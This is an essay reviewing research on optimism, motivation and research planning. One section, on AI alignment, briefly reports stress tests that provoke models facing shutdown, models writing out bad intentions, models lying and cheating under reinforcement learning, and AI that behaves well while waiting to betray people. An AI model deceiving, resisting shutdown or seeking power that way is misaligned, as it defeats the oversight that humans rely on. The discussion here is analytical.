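In experiment 1A, 80 people read about characters such as Jane, who had just invested in a new business, and learned her true chance of success. They then said what she should believe her chance was. When Jane needed motivation to work hard, they thought she should overestimate it by about 8 percentage points. When she had important decisions to make, such as how to plan her other finances, their answers were close to the truth. In experiment 1B, 83 people supplied their own estimates of the true chance, and the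 pattern was the same. This advice matches how people behaved in the mindset experiment by Taylor and Gollwitzer.

In experiment 2, 305 people considered characters whose chance of success was 70% according to the best information available. Participants thought that believing the chance was 85% would raise the real chance by about 3 points for a character with a good deal of control over the outcome, but by only half a point for one with little control, such as a silent investor. They thought pessimism would have a larger effect, with a belief of 55% lowering the chance by about 10 points for a character with control and 7 for one with little. So by their estimates, an optimist with control who believes 85% has a real chance of about 73% and is still overconfident by about 12 points.

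Experiment 3 tested whether optimism improves scores. In experiment 3A, 102 people guessed the ages of strangers in photographs. After a practice round, the experimenters told a randomly chosen half that they would probably get 70% right on the real test, and told the others 30%. The first group then expected to score 66% and the second 44%. Observers, who knew how the experiment worked and could win money for accurate predictions, estimated each group's score. Experiment 3C repeated this with a maths test, first online and then in person at the University of California, Berkeley. Experiment 3D added a group that received no feedback.

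In experiment 4, 310 people searched for Waldo, a character hidden in crowded cartoon scenes. The experimenters told some of them to expect to beat 75% of test-takers and the others to expect to finish in the bottom quarter. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers, or of Waldos found, in each experiment.

| Test | Optimistic group | Pessimistic group | Actual gap (points) | Gap observers predicted (points) |
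|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 42.7% | 39.4% | 3.3 | 14.2 |
| Maths, online | 45.3% | 44.0% | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| Maths, in person | 54.4% | 54.0% | 0.4 | 28.9 |
| Maths, with a no-feedback group | 38.4% | 45.0% | −6.6 | 14.6 |
| Finding Waldo | 46.4% | 44.1% | 2.3 | 17.2 |

The optimists never scored significantly higher than the pessimists. In the one significant result, the pessimists scored higher, but Tenney and colleagues think that group happened to be better at maths, because the difference stopped being significant after adjusting for practice scores.

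The observers' mistake was hard to remove. In experiment 3B, 60 new observers still predicted a gap of 14 points after being told exactly how optimistic each group in the age-guessing test had been. In experiment 5A, 135 students saw profiles of people who had taken the maths test, including their practice scores and how hard they had found it, and still predicted higher scores for the optimists. In experiment 5B, nine students judged 99 profiles each, and relied on optimism more than its actual link with scores justified.

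These experiments rule out gains as large as the observers predicted, but they don't show that optimism has no effect on performance. The margins of error in the age-guessing and online maths tests leave room for a true gain of 8 or 9 points, which would matter to many people. Tenney and colleagues also say that optimism might help more in tasks where success depends almost entirely on effort.

Optimism made people persist longer. Those who expected to do well at finding Waldo searched for 15.0 minutes on average, about 21% longer than the 12.4 minutes for the others. They found about 5% more Waldos, but that difference may have been due to chance. Tenney and colleagues describe a similar result from a 1990 study of 64 undergraduates. Students whom the experimenter led to feel more capable attempted more problems but didn't solve more of them correctly.

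Every picture contained Waldo, and the participants knew it. They could waste time by searching badly, but not by searching for something that wasn't there. A researcher who spends 21% longer on a method that can't work gains nothing from the extra time.

### Expecting success and daydreaming about it

Tenney and colleagues changed people's expectations, meaning their judgements of how likely success was. The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen distinguishes these from fantasies, pleasant images of a future that may or may not be likely. In 1991 she and Thomas Wadden published a study of 25 obese women in a weight-loss programme. After a year, the women who had expected to succeed had lost about 26 pounds more than those who had doubted it. But women with very positive fantasies about being slim had lost about 24 pounds less than those with more negative ones.

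Oettingen and Doris Mayer found the same pattern in 2002 among graduates looking for work, students hoping to start a romance, students awaiting an exam and patients recovering from hip replacements. Two years later, the graduates who had fantasised most about success had sent fewer applications and were earning less.

One explanation is that people who picture success enjoy some of it in advance and so feel less need to work for it. In experiments published in 2011, Heather Kappes and Oettingen led some participants to have positive fantasies and found that this lowered their energy, which they measured partly by blood pressure. This is a problem for Bovens's account of hope, which depends on picturing a good outcome. A researcher who often imagines humanity's survival may keep an honest credence and still work less to bring it about. Chignell's hopeful prisoner is less likely to lose motivation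 this way, since focusing on escape as possible leads him to look for a way out.

The results that favor positive expectations call for more caution. The study did not assign the women's expectations, and those who expected to lose weight may have known they had done it before. When Tenney and colleagues assigned expectations at random, the advantage in performance nearly disappeared.

Oettingen's remedy for idle fantasy is mental contrasting, in which you imagine the outcome you want and then the main obstacle in yourself or your situation. A student might picture passing an exam and then her phone lighting up on the desk. People often add a plan, such as "if it lights up, I will put it in a drawer".

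Two meta-analyses found small to moderate benefits from mental contrasting. In 2019, Ailie Cross and David Sheffield combined 12 studies of health behaviour, with 1,528 participants. They found an effect of 0.28 standard deviations within four weeks, which means that the average person who used the technique did better than about 61% of those who didn't. The effect was 0.38 in the few studies that lasted up to three months. In 2021, Guoxia Wang and colleagues found an effect of 0.34 for mental contrasting combined with if-then plans, from 24 comparisons and 15,907 participants.

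People can use mental contrasting without raising their credence in success. In a 2001 paper, Oettingen, Hyeon-ju Pak and Karoline Schnetter reported that it makes commitment depend more on expectations, so that people who expect to succeed commit more firmly and those who don't expect to succeed disengage. A researcher who gives her method a 10% chance might therefore become less committed to it after picturing the obstacles. That is useful if she has a better option, but not if 10% is the best chance anyone has. She could instead apply the technique to something she expects to achieve, such as finishing this month's experiment, without changing her estimate of the method.

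### When confidence lowers effort

Psychologists call a person's belief that she can do a particular task "self-efficacy". Hundreds of studies have found that people with more of it perform better. But capable people have good reason to be confident, so this correlation doesn't show that confidence helped. Some researchers follow the same people over time to see whether each person does better after she becomes more confident.

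In *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance*, Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues (2002) had 87 undergraduates play several rounds of a logic game and raised the self-efficacy of 43 of them, which made them perform worse in the next round. In a second study, with 104 undergraduates, those with higher self-efficacy became overconfident and made more logic errors.

Vancouver and colleagues draw on William Powers's theory that people work to close the gap between where they are and where they want to be. A confident player thinks she has nearly solved the puzzle, so she puts less effort into the next move.

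In 2008 Vancouver and two colleagues found that low confidence made people less likely to attempt a task, but led them to allow more time for it when they did. *Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive* (Beck and Schmidt, 2018) describes the experiment. Participants had three minutes to click on as many moving squares as they could. Before each square appeared, they learned its size and chose how long to allow for it, from nothing to 10 seconds. They often skipped the smallest squares, which they were least confident of hitting, but when they did try, they allowed more time for small squares than for large ones.

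Albert Bandura, who introduced the concept of self-efficacy, rejected the claim that it can do harm. In *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003), he and Edwin Locke cited nine meta-analyses that they said contradicted Vancouver's findings. Bandura later listed 20 flaws in Vancouver's studies, including that the researchers had discarded participants who guessed the solution on their first try. On a web page at Ohio University, Vancouver answered that 15 of these criticisms were false or mostly false and the other five true but trivial.

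The nine meta-analyses don't settle the matter, because more confident people can perform better than others even if each person performs no better, or worse, when she is more confident. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Within-Person Self-Efficacy Domain* (Sitzmann and Yeo, 2013) examined the link within each person. A person's self-efficacy correlated with her later performance at 0.23, but this fell to a nonsignificant 0.06 after adjusting for people's tendency to improve and grow more confident with practice. Past performance correlated more strongly with confidence, at about 0.40, and most of that correlation remained after the same adjustment.

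*Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation* (2006) reports that, in a classroom and a laboratory, good performance raised students' self-efficacy, but higher self-efficacy didn't lead to better performance afterwards. This suggests that confidence is mostly a result of doing well.

Vancouver's results also don't mean that managers should undermine people's confidence. *Finding a Between-Person Negative Effect of Self-Efficacy on Performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which self-efficacy lowered people's motivation and the quality of their work on each task, but increased the number of tasks they took on. Beck and Schmidt likewise think that easing off on one task can be sensible because it leaves time for others. A student who is sure of question 2 in a timed exam should move on to question 3, and in their study of a maths test, people who felt confident cut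 their time mainly when time was short. A researcher with several experiments to run may also gain by spending less time on the ones she is confident she understands, provided she is right.

*Self-efficacy and nontask performance at work* (Fida, Marzocchi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 176 papers on whether self-efficacy is associated with being a helpful or disruptive colleague. The review has little bearing on whether confidence makes people better at the work itself.

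### Inventors and entrepreneurs

Laboratory tests last minutes and use problems known to have answers, whereas inventors may spend years on something that will never sell. The Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo assesses inventions for a fee before they reach the market and advises inventors on whether to continue. *Innovation Exit* (Åstebro and Simons, 2003) describes a telephone survey of people, mostly Canadians, who had come up with inventions between 1976 and 1993. About three-quarters of those approached took part, which gave 1,095 responses.

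Åstebro (2003), in *The Return to Independent Invention*, examined 1,091 of the inventions and found that only 75 had reached the market. Of those 75, 60% lost money and the median return was −7%. But six returned more than 1,400%, which helped raise the average return across all 1,091 to 11.4%.

*Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (2007), by Åstebro, Scott Jeffrey and Gordon Adomdza, studies inventors whom the assessors had advised to stop. After this advice, 29% kept spending money and 51% kept spending time. Optimists spent 166% more money than pessimists. Past spending also mattered, and inventors who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. Inventors' overconfidence in their own judgement made no difference. Adomdza's earlier thesis, *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, found that an illusion of control also kept inventors going.

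The assessors were usually right. Daniel Kahneman reports in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that only five of the 411 inventions with the lowest grade reached the market, and none of the five succeeded. In this case optimism increased persistence in the wrong projects, since nearly all the inventors who received that grade would have been better off stopping. But the inventors weren't assigned their optimism at random, so something else about them may explain part of the difference in spending.

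Entrepreneurs' earnings support the same conclusion. Barton Hamilton estimated in 2000 that the median American entrepreneur earned 35% less after ten years in business than he could have as an employee. Åstebro and Simons mention three explanations economists have offered for such poor returns. Entrepreneurs may be wishful thinkers, they may value things other than money, such as being their own boss, or they may accept low average earnings for a small chance of a fortune.

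A 2019 study by David de Meza and colleagues tested the first explanation more directly, using a survey that followed British households for 18 years. They measured people's optimism while they were still employees, by comparing their forecasts of their finances with what then happened. Among those who later ran businesses, people with above-average optimism earned about 30% less than those with below-average optimism. A 2009 study of 201 founders by Keith Hmieleski and Robert Baron similarly found that the new firms of more optimistic founders grew more slowly.

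Optimists may earn less because they run their businesses badly, or because they start businesses that a realist would turn down. Suppose someone earns £35,000 and has an idea for a business that would bring in £25,000. A realist keeps her job, but an optimist who expects £45,000 resigns, and she will then earn less than other business owners even if she works harder. De Meza's data can't fully separate these explanations, but the second is enough to produce a gap. So an optimist can persist and perform well in a business she should not have started.

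### Research that gives slow answers

A researcher working on a hard problem may not learn for years whether her approach was sound, so not every finding from studies with quick results applies to her. The finding that optimism increases persistence probably does, because it appears both in a twelve-minute puzzle and in projects that last for years, although the evidence from the longer projects is correlational. We know less about how long the effect of encouragement lasts. The Waldo searchers had heard one hopeful prediction a few minutes earlier, whereas a researcher would have to stay encouraged through several years of mixed results.

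Vancouver's finding may apply more strongly to a researcher than to his students. His students got information after every move, and the confident ones still reasoned badly from it. Aaron Schmidt and Richard DeShon tested the role of feedback in 2010. People who felt more capable went on to do better when they could see clearly how well they were doing, but worse when they could not, presumably because nothing corrected their impression that they had done enough. Research with slow or ambiguous results is closer to the unclear condition, so a researcher who feels sure of her method may run fewer checks and be slower to discover that she needed them.

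The inventors are the closest match to her situation, because they worked for years with a small chance of a large reward. But they could pay for an assessment that predicted failure well. A researcher developing a new AI safety method has reviewers and colleagues, but none of them has a record of hundreds of correct predictions about such methods. Their advice to stop therefore deserves less weight than the Waterloo assessors' advice did, and a researcher who ignores it isn't necessarily making the inventors' mistake. She is also less likely to find out if she is making it, and the money and time she has already spent will push her to continue whether or not the method is sound.

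## What optimistic assumptions do to the choice of plans

Optimism can affect which project a researcher chooses, as well as whether she persists with it. In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (2024), Raymond Arnold describes a habit that Yudkowsky often complains about. Someone proposes a plan that rests on a doubtful assumption. When challenged, they answer that if the assumption is false we are doomed anyway, so we might as well assume it is true. Others go further and persuade themselves that the assumption was reasonable all along.

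### When "we are lost anyway" is a good argument

The argument is sometimes valid. Suppose an assumption holds with probability *p*. For any plan,

chance of success = *p* × (chance if the assumption holds) + (1 − *p*) × (chance if it fails)

If every available plan has the same chance of success when the assumption fails, the best plan is the one that does best when the assumption holds. So the argument for acting on the assumption requires that, in worlds where the assumption fails, no other plan does better and acting on the assumption does no harm.

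When both are true, *p* drops out of the comparison. The plan is the best one available whether *p* is 5% or 95%, so a researcher who honestly says 5% will choose it too. The argument can justify acting on the assumption, but it gives her no reason to believe it. (She still needs *p* to decide whether the plan is worth her time at all.)

Ladish separates "comfortable improbabilities" from things that must go right for humanity to survive, which he thinks people may work on even if success is unlikely. For example, no test of an AI system will help if an AI has already taken over the world, so people who design tests can safely assume that none has. "Alignment is easy" isn't a necessary condition, because humanity might survive even if alignment is hard, perhaps by building AI more slowly or closely guarding untrusted systems.

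The argument gets weaker each time someone uses it. Suppose a plan needs three independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true. All three hold only 2.7% of the time, so the plan can't have a better chance than that, and a dull plan with a 4% chance would beat it. The planner also has to claim that humanity is lost in the other 97.3% of cases, which is much harder to defend than the same claim about 70% of them. (If the assumptions tend to be true together, the 2.7% rises, but it can't exceed 30%.)

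A commenter on Ladish's post recalled Yudkowsky saying that you get to make an optimistic assumption "approximately once". The right number depends on how likely the assumptions are, since five independent assumptions that are each 95% likely still have a 77% chance of all being true. But someone who adopts them one at a time, as each difficulty comes up, may never multiply the probabilities.

A plan's possible harms also matter more as its assumptions become less likely to hold. If a plan raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points when all three assumptions hold, it adds only 0.27 points overall. It will do more harm than good if it lowers the chance by about 0.28 points in all the other cases, for example by reassuring a government that was about to act. Another commenter, discussing *Magic*, pointed out that the next few turns may go less badly than the player fears, in which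 case she would do better with ordinary good moves than by staking the game on one card.

### A choice between two plans

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two programmes (the figures are invented). Plan A refines companies' current methods for aligning AI systems. It succeeds 60% of the time if alignment is easy and 1% of the time if it is hard. Plan B develops ways to use AI systems safely even if they aren't aligned. It succeeds 30% of the time if alignment is easy and 10% of the time if it is hard. The funder's evidence supports a 20% probability that alignment is easy.

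- Plan A: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 1% = 12.8%
- Plan B: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14.0%

She should choose plan B. But if she has talked herself into a credence of 0.6 that alignment is easy, plan A seems to have a 36.4% chance of success and plan B only 22%. So she chooses plan A, whose real chance is still 12.8%.

She can't defend this by saying that humanity is lost anyway if alignment is hard, because plan B has a 10% chance in that case. If plan B also had a 1% chance in that case, plan A would be better at any credence above zero, and she wouldn't need to inflate hers.

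Her optimism might still help overall by making everyone work harder. For that, plan A's chance would have to rise from 12.8% to above 14%, a gain of just over 9%. A gain that large isn't absurd, but the best evidence from the experiments on optimism suggests a smaller one. People who expected to do well at finding Waldo found only about 5% more, possibly by luck, and a 5% gain would take plan A to just 13.4%.

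The gain she needs depends heavily on her honest credence:

| Honest credence that alignment is easy | Plan A | Plan B | Gain plan A needs from extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.0% | 11.0% | 178% |
| 0.1 | 6.9% | 12.0% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 12.8% | 14.0% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 18.7% | 16.0% | None |

Plan A is the better choice anyway if someone's real credence is above about 0.23. A false credence of 0.6 therefore does little damage to the choice of someone who is already fairly optimistic. It does a lot of damage to the choices of people who think the odds are terrible, and they are the ones who most want encouragement.

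### Arnold's planning exercise

The funder raised her credence for morale. Arnold saw people do something similar when they only needed a plan. He had them play *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players push blocks around to change the rules. Players normally experiment as they go, but Arnold asked his participants to write down a complete solution first, give a probability for each step, and try to get it right on the first attempt. If they didn't know how something in the level worked, they had to guess.

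Three fairly young alignment researchers did the exercise, each alone with Arnold. Two were new to the game and had reached a harder level after solving a few easy ones, and the third had played a little before. Each studied the level, decided that it was basically impossible unless some questionable assumption was true, and put the chance that it was true at about 70%. When the plan failed, they found another assumption that they wouldn't normally have thought likely, gave that about 70% too, and failed again. All nine of their predictions were wrong, and only one of them lowered a later estimate, to 60%.

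If those credences had been calibrated, the chance of all nine failing would have been about 1 in 38,000. The forecasts were therefore almost certainly overconfident, even though the sample is tiny. The exercise doesn't show how common the mistake is, and Arnold had no control group, such as people who judged the same assumptions without needing them for a plan. His girlfriend saw similar results with another group of young people, one of whom was "90% sure".

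A later group, which included more experienced people and several pessimists, did better. One person solved the level on the first attempt. Another failed but had given a suitably low chance of success. A third, whom Arnold calls Bob, made three attempts, giving each about a 50% chance. Bob had expected surprises but made kinds of mistakes Bob hadn't considered, and came away doubting whether long-term planning works. Even if all three attempts failed, a calibrated person would get that result one time in eight, so Bob's estimates were much more defensible than the first group's. We can't tell whether experience, pessimism or an easier level made the difference.

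The first group's reasoning had some basis. The game's designer made sure that every level has a solution, so ruling out other solutions is evidence for the one that remains. Suppose a player starts by giving 10% to her odd guess, 40% to some solution she hasn't thought of, and 50% to there being no solution. Once she remembers that the level must have a solution, her guess rises to 20%. To reach 70% from the same 10%, she would have had to give only about 4% to solutions she hadn't thought of. The three researchers seem to have assumed that there was no other solution because they couldn't see one.

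Alignment isn't guaranteed to have a solution, so a researcher who can see only one way to succeed has no grounds for even the rise from 10% to 20%. The comparison between puzzles and real problems is less clear in other respects. Arnold notes that puzzles are more deliberately counterintuitive, but they are also clearer and mostly easier, and players find out immediately whether they were right.

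Arnold also noticed in his own play that a feeling of progress can mislead. In some games he kept making choices that gave him ten extra units of production, then reached a stage where he needed a hundred, which would have taken a quite different kind of thinking. A researcher whose experiments on current AI systems go well may be in the same position. She is making progress, but Arnold thinks nobody has direct evidence that it will help with a superintelligent system.

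### Optimism that follows evidence

Some people have become more optimistic about alignment because of what they have seen AI systems do. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher, had left his AI safety job a month earlier because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work.

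In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, reports that the company's models from September and November 2025 did much better on his team's alignment tests than those from May. In these tests, one AI system puts another into a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to provoke it into misbehaving. A third system judges the result. The scores improved while companies were expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success and which many people feared would make AI systems deceptive.

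How much the funder should update on these results depends on how likely they would have been if alignment is hard. Suppose they had a 95% chance of appearing if alignment is easy. If they had a 70% chance when it is hard, her credence that alignment is easy should rise from 20% to about 25%, and she should switch to plan A. If they had a 90% chance when it is hard, her credence should rise only to about 21%, and she should stay with plan B.

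Evan Hubinger, Leike's colleague at Anthropic, gives reasons to think the same results were likely either way. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he says that people can still check what current models do, and that the misaligned behaviour they have found was easy to spot, partly because the models wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning. He worries most about heavy training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, because these reward an AI for gaining resources and influence. In early 2024 he put the chance of such training being catastrophic at 20–25%, and he thinks companies have barely begun it.

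Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), accepts that the apparent niceness of current chatbots is some evidence about them. He attributes it to their learning mainly by imitating human writing, in which kindness usually isn't a cover for betrayal. But he expects later AI to learn by reinforcement alone, and thinks it would by default treat people as things to exploit. He also points out that selecting for nice behaviour can't distinguish an AI that will stay nice from one that is waiting for a chance to turn on us, since both behave well for now. Leike's scores can't distinguish them either.

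However, Byrnes also cited reports that newer models lied and cheated more as reinforcement learning increased, but Leike's later scores improved. Byrnes had allowed for some improvement, because companies could fix badly designed training tasks that rewarded cheating.

*An Explication of Alignment Optimism* argues that because progress has been gradual, the first AI systems to transform the economy may still be rather stupid, and people could use them for safety research. Its writer thinks this makes such research, and methods of controlling untrusted AI, look more viable. But the writer also thinks "Claude is nice" is a poor answer to worries like Hubinger's, trusts current models mostly because they are too weak to seize power, and still considers a 50% p(doom) reasonable.

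This is optimism about plan B. If it raised plan B's chance of success in the hard case from 10% to 15%, its overall chance would be 18%, and the funder would have better odds without believing that alignment is easier. A commenter warned that most of the risk comes from the far more capable systems that would follow a few years later, so the gain depends on using the early systems well.

### Signs that a credence is convenient

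An optimist who follows the evidence should be able to say what would make her less optimistic. Leike's record is fairly good here. Early in 2025 the behaviour of new models made him nervous enough to write an internal memo, which he later decided "didn't age well". So he had become less optimistic after bad news before good news made him more optimistic. He also reports that his team made little progress in 2025 on overseeing hard tasks whose results are difficult to judge.

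Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), calls himself "fairly convinced" and invites readers to present counter-evidence. Naming that evidence beforehand would be stronger, but we can infer some of it from his argument. He thinks developers can fail many times and learn from it, because progress is smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. A sudden leap in a new model's capabilities would therefore count heavily against his view, though by then it might be late to change course.

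Larger revisions need stronger evidence. Hubinger once gave a 5–10% chance that scaling up a model's initial training on text would cause catastrophic misalignment by itself. After years of scaling without this happening, he lowered it to 1–5%. Dalrymple's revision from 40–50% to 5–8% requires much stronger evidence, somewhere between 8 and 19 times as likely if AI doesn't cause extinction as if it does. Several independent pieces of evidence could add up to that, but one year of well-behaved models probably couldn't, if Hubinger is right about how little such a year tests.

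We can also ask whether the credence came before the plan. In Arnold's exercise, the player came up with the 70% only when they needed it. Garriga-Alonso published his argument in November 2025 and left his job in December, so he seems to have changed his plan to fit his belief.

Leike's case is harder to judge. In a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he already said that his approach to aligning very capable AI was "pretty likely" to work, so the test scores of 2025 can't have caused that optimism. He did have an argument for it, that checking a piece of work is easier than producing it, and people naturally choose plans they already believe in. But outsiders should give more weight to his evidence than to his confidence, since he was confident before he had most of the evidence.

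Anyone acting on a hopeful assumption should write down their credence in it. The right time for a team to do this is before anyone says which plan depends on the assumption.

Arnold has no proven remedy, but he is more hopeful about researchers who list their basic assumptions and ask what they would do if those were wrong. He also favours people who have worked on several kinds of problem and found out where their intuitions stop working. He warns that forecasting skill may not carry over, because he became well calibrated on a training game within a couple of hours but found this didn't help much with questions he cared about.

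Pessimists can have convenient credences too. A campaigner for halting AI development has a stronger case if alignment is hard, so she has a motive to dismiss every well-behaved model as faking. Byrnes avoids the simplest form of this mistake. He counts good behaviour as evidence about current systems and says concern about them should rise if reinforcement learning comes to dominate their training. But the future AI he worries about most doesn't exist yet, so a long run of good results from today's models would do little to change his mind about it.

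## Whether a research community gains from overconfident members

A false credence usually leads a researcher to choose a worse plan. But a field needs different people to work on different plans, and it may do better if some of them overrate approaches that most of their colleagues think are inferior.

### Dividing researchers between approaches

Suppose ten researchers each choose one of two approaches to a problem, at most one of which can work (the figures are invented). If *n* of them take the first approach, it succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5^n). For the second approach, the probability is 0.3(1 − 0.5^n). The first approach's chance of success can never exceed 60%, and each extra person halves the distance to that limit.

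All ten agree that the first approach is twice as promising as the second. Their chance of solving the problem is 0.60 if they all work on the first approach and 0.87 if five work on each.

| On the first approach | On the second | First succeeds | Second succeeds | Problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 59.9% | 0% | 59.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 59.9% | 15.0% | 74.9% |
| 7 | 3 | 59.5% | 26.3% | 85.8% |
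| 6 | 4 | 59.1% | 28.1% | 87.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 58.1% | 29.1% | 87.2% |

The tenth person on the first approach adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, but would add 15 percentage points by working alone on the second.

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) uses models of this kind to argue that a community can do badly even if each member chooses sensibly. Kitcher imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or guess and build models from toy parts. Each has a better chance with crystallography, so they all use it. But only model-building can reveal this structure, so they never find it.

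Suppose instead that the chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery. If an approach succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so a crowded approach is less attractive. In the example above, each of ten chemists on the first approach has a 6% chance of the prize, and one who moved to the second would have 15%. Chemists keep moving until seven are on the first approach and three on the second, when anyone who switched would lower her own chance. The field's chance of solving the problem is then 86%, which is almost the best possible and doesn't require anyone to hold a false belief.

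The philosopher Michael Strevens has made a similar case for the priority rule, which gives credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. According to the lecture notes *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), he thinks the rule encourages a useful variety of methods.

These researchers pursue an approach without believing it is the best one, as Fleisher's entomologist does when she endorses a neglected theory. Kitcher points out that this makes sense only because of what other people are doing. Someone who worked alone and cared only about having true beliefs would have no reason to develop a theory that is probably false.

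### Where credit falls short

Competition for credit works less well when an approach looks poor. Suppose new evidence lowers the second approach's limit from 30% to 5%. The field would still do best with three people on it, which would give a 64% chance of success, compared with 60% if nobody worked on it. But the first person to move would have only a 2.5% chance of the prize, compared with 6% if she stayed, so nobody would move. A researcher who wrongly thought the limit was 20% would expect a 10% chance of the prize. She would move, and her mistake would raise the field's chance of success by 2.4 percentage points.

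The history of geology offers something like the best case for overconfidence. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no available force could move the continents. The geologist Alexander du Toit went on developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because a few people kept working on the theory, even if their choice was irrational on the evidence they had.

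Credit can also fail to spread researchers across approaches when an approach needs several people to make progress. Suppose that twenty researchers are all on the first approach, the limits are still 60% and 30%, and an approach needs six people to reach its limit. On the S-shaped curve that Kitcher uses for such cases, one person who moved to the second approach alone would have about a 2% chance of the prize, against 3% if she stayed. If a laboratory of three moved together, each member would have a 5% chance. So a director who can bring her students with her may help the field.

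### How a field can drop the better method

An approach can also lose its supporters through bad luck. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer published a study of stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. He found no bacteria living there, partly because he used a stain that doesn't show them well. Most researchers then gave up the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall won the 2005 Nobel Prize in medicine for showing that bacteria do cause these ulcers.

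The philosopher Kevin Zollman built a model of how this can happen to people who reason well. It works as follows:

1. Researchers choose between an old treatment, which they know works half the time, and a new one, which works either a little more or a little less often than that.
2. Each starts with a random credence that the new treatment is better.
3. In every round, those whose credence is above 0.5 give the new treatment to a batch of patients, and the others give the old one.
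4. Each researcher sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to, updates her credence by Bayes's rule, and chooses again.

Giving patients the old treatment produces no evidence about the new one, so if everyone's credence that the new treatment is better falls below 0.5, the community permanently stops testing it.

Suppose the new treatment works 60% of the time, and four researchers are unsure only whether the figure is 60% or 40%. They start with credences of 0.55, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.65 that the new treatment is better than the old one. Each treats ten patients, and everybody sees all the results. On average 24 of the 40 patients would recover, but this time only 19 do. (Fewer than half would recover about 7% of the time.) This result is 2.25 times as likely if the true figure is 40% as if it is 60%, so the four credences fall to about 0.35, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.45. All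 four researchers go back to the old treatment, so they never discover their mistake.

A stubborn colleague could prevent this. If the fourth researcher had started at 0.75, her credence would have fallen only to 0.57, and she would have treated ten more patients. If six recovered, as we should expect, this would exactly cancel the first round's unfavorable results. Everyone would return to their starting credence and resume testing.

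Sparse communication could prevent it too. Suppose the four sit in a ring and each sees only her own results and those of the people on either side. Going round the ring, they record 3, 4, 6 and 6 recoveries. The third researcher sees 16 recoveries out of 30, and her credence rises from 0.6 to 0.77. The fourth sees 15 out of 30, which favours neither figure, so her credence stays at 0.65. The first two give up for now, but the other two go on testing and may persuade them to resume.

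Zollman simulated a much harder problem, in which the new treatment worked 50.1% of the time. Well-connected groups agreed sooner but settled on the worse treatment more often. When he gave the researchers strong starting opinions, which take a lot of evidence to shift, well-connected groups were more reliable. But when he combined strong opinions with sparse communication, more groups were still divided after 10,000 rounds. A field needs what Zollman calls transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends.

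Zollman's model sets researchers' opinions at random, so they are not all stubborn in the same direction. If all ten researchers in the first example overrated the first approach, they would still all choose it, and their chance would remain 60%. So a field gains from overconfident members only if they are overconfident about different things, which is unlikely when they read the same papers and work for the same few companies.

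### How much to trust the network models

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's simulations with many other settings. With ten researchers and batches of 1,000 patients, the advantage of a ring over a fully connected group was under two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared when the treatment worked 52.5% of the time.

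Larger groups also gained little from sparse communication. With 100 researchers and the original 50.1%, the ring always found the better treatment, and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time. The ring took 1,977 rounds on average, and the connected group took 20. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse communication helps only when a question is hard to settle because there are few researchers, little data or almost no difference between the methods. Otherwise it only slows the group down.

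Questions about aligning AI may be hard to settle in this sense, since the field is small and its results are ambiguous. In the model, every patient is a fair sample of what the treatment does, so enough patients will reveal the truth. But if Hubinger is right that tests on current AI systems reveal little about later ones, a stubborn minority could go on testing for years without finding out who was right.

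Small changes to the model can also change its results. Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, altered Zollman's assumptions about what counts as success, how scientists interact and how they choose what to work on. They found that the effect of connecting scientists depends heavily on such assumptions. *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* goes further and argues that models of this class don't justify conclusions about real science.

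The value of diversity has better support than any particular way of producing it. Rosenstock and colleagues note that all the models they discuss need some transient diversity. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reviews laboratory experiments in which groups searching for the best solution to a problem sometimes did better when members could see less of one another's work. These experiments were short, though, and the participants' careers were not at stake.

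### Confirmation bias in groups

Researchers have used newer models to study whether a group can gain from a bias that would make its members worse at learning alone. *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2026) defines confirmation bias as a tendency to seek out and trust information that fits one's beliefs, and to resist information that doesn't.

Gabriel and O'Connor (2024), in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, simulated groups whose members have confirmation bias. Moderate bias often improved the group's learning, but a stronger form could harm it. Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk, in *Moderate confirmation bias enhances collective decision-making*, also found a benefit with a different kind of simulated learner, one that gives unequal weight to welcome and unwelcome results.

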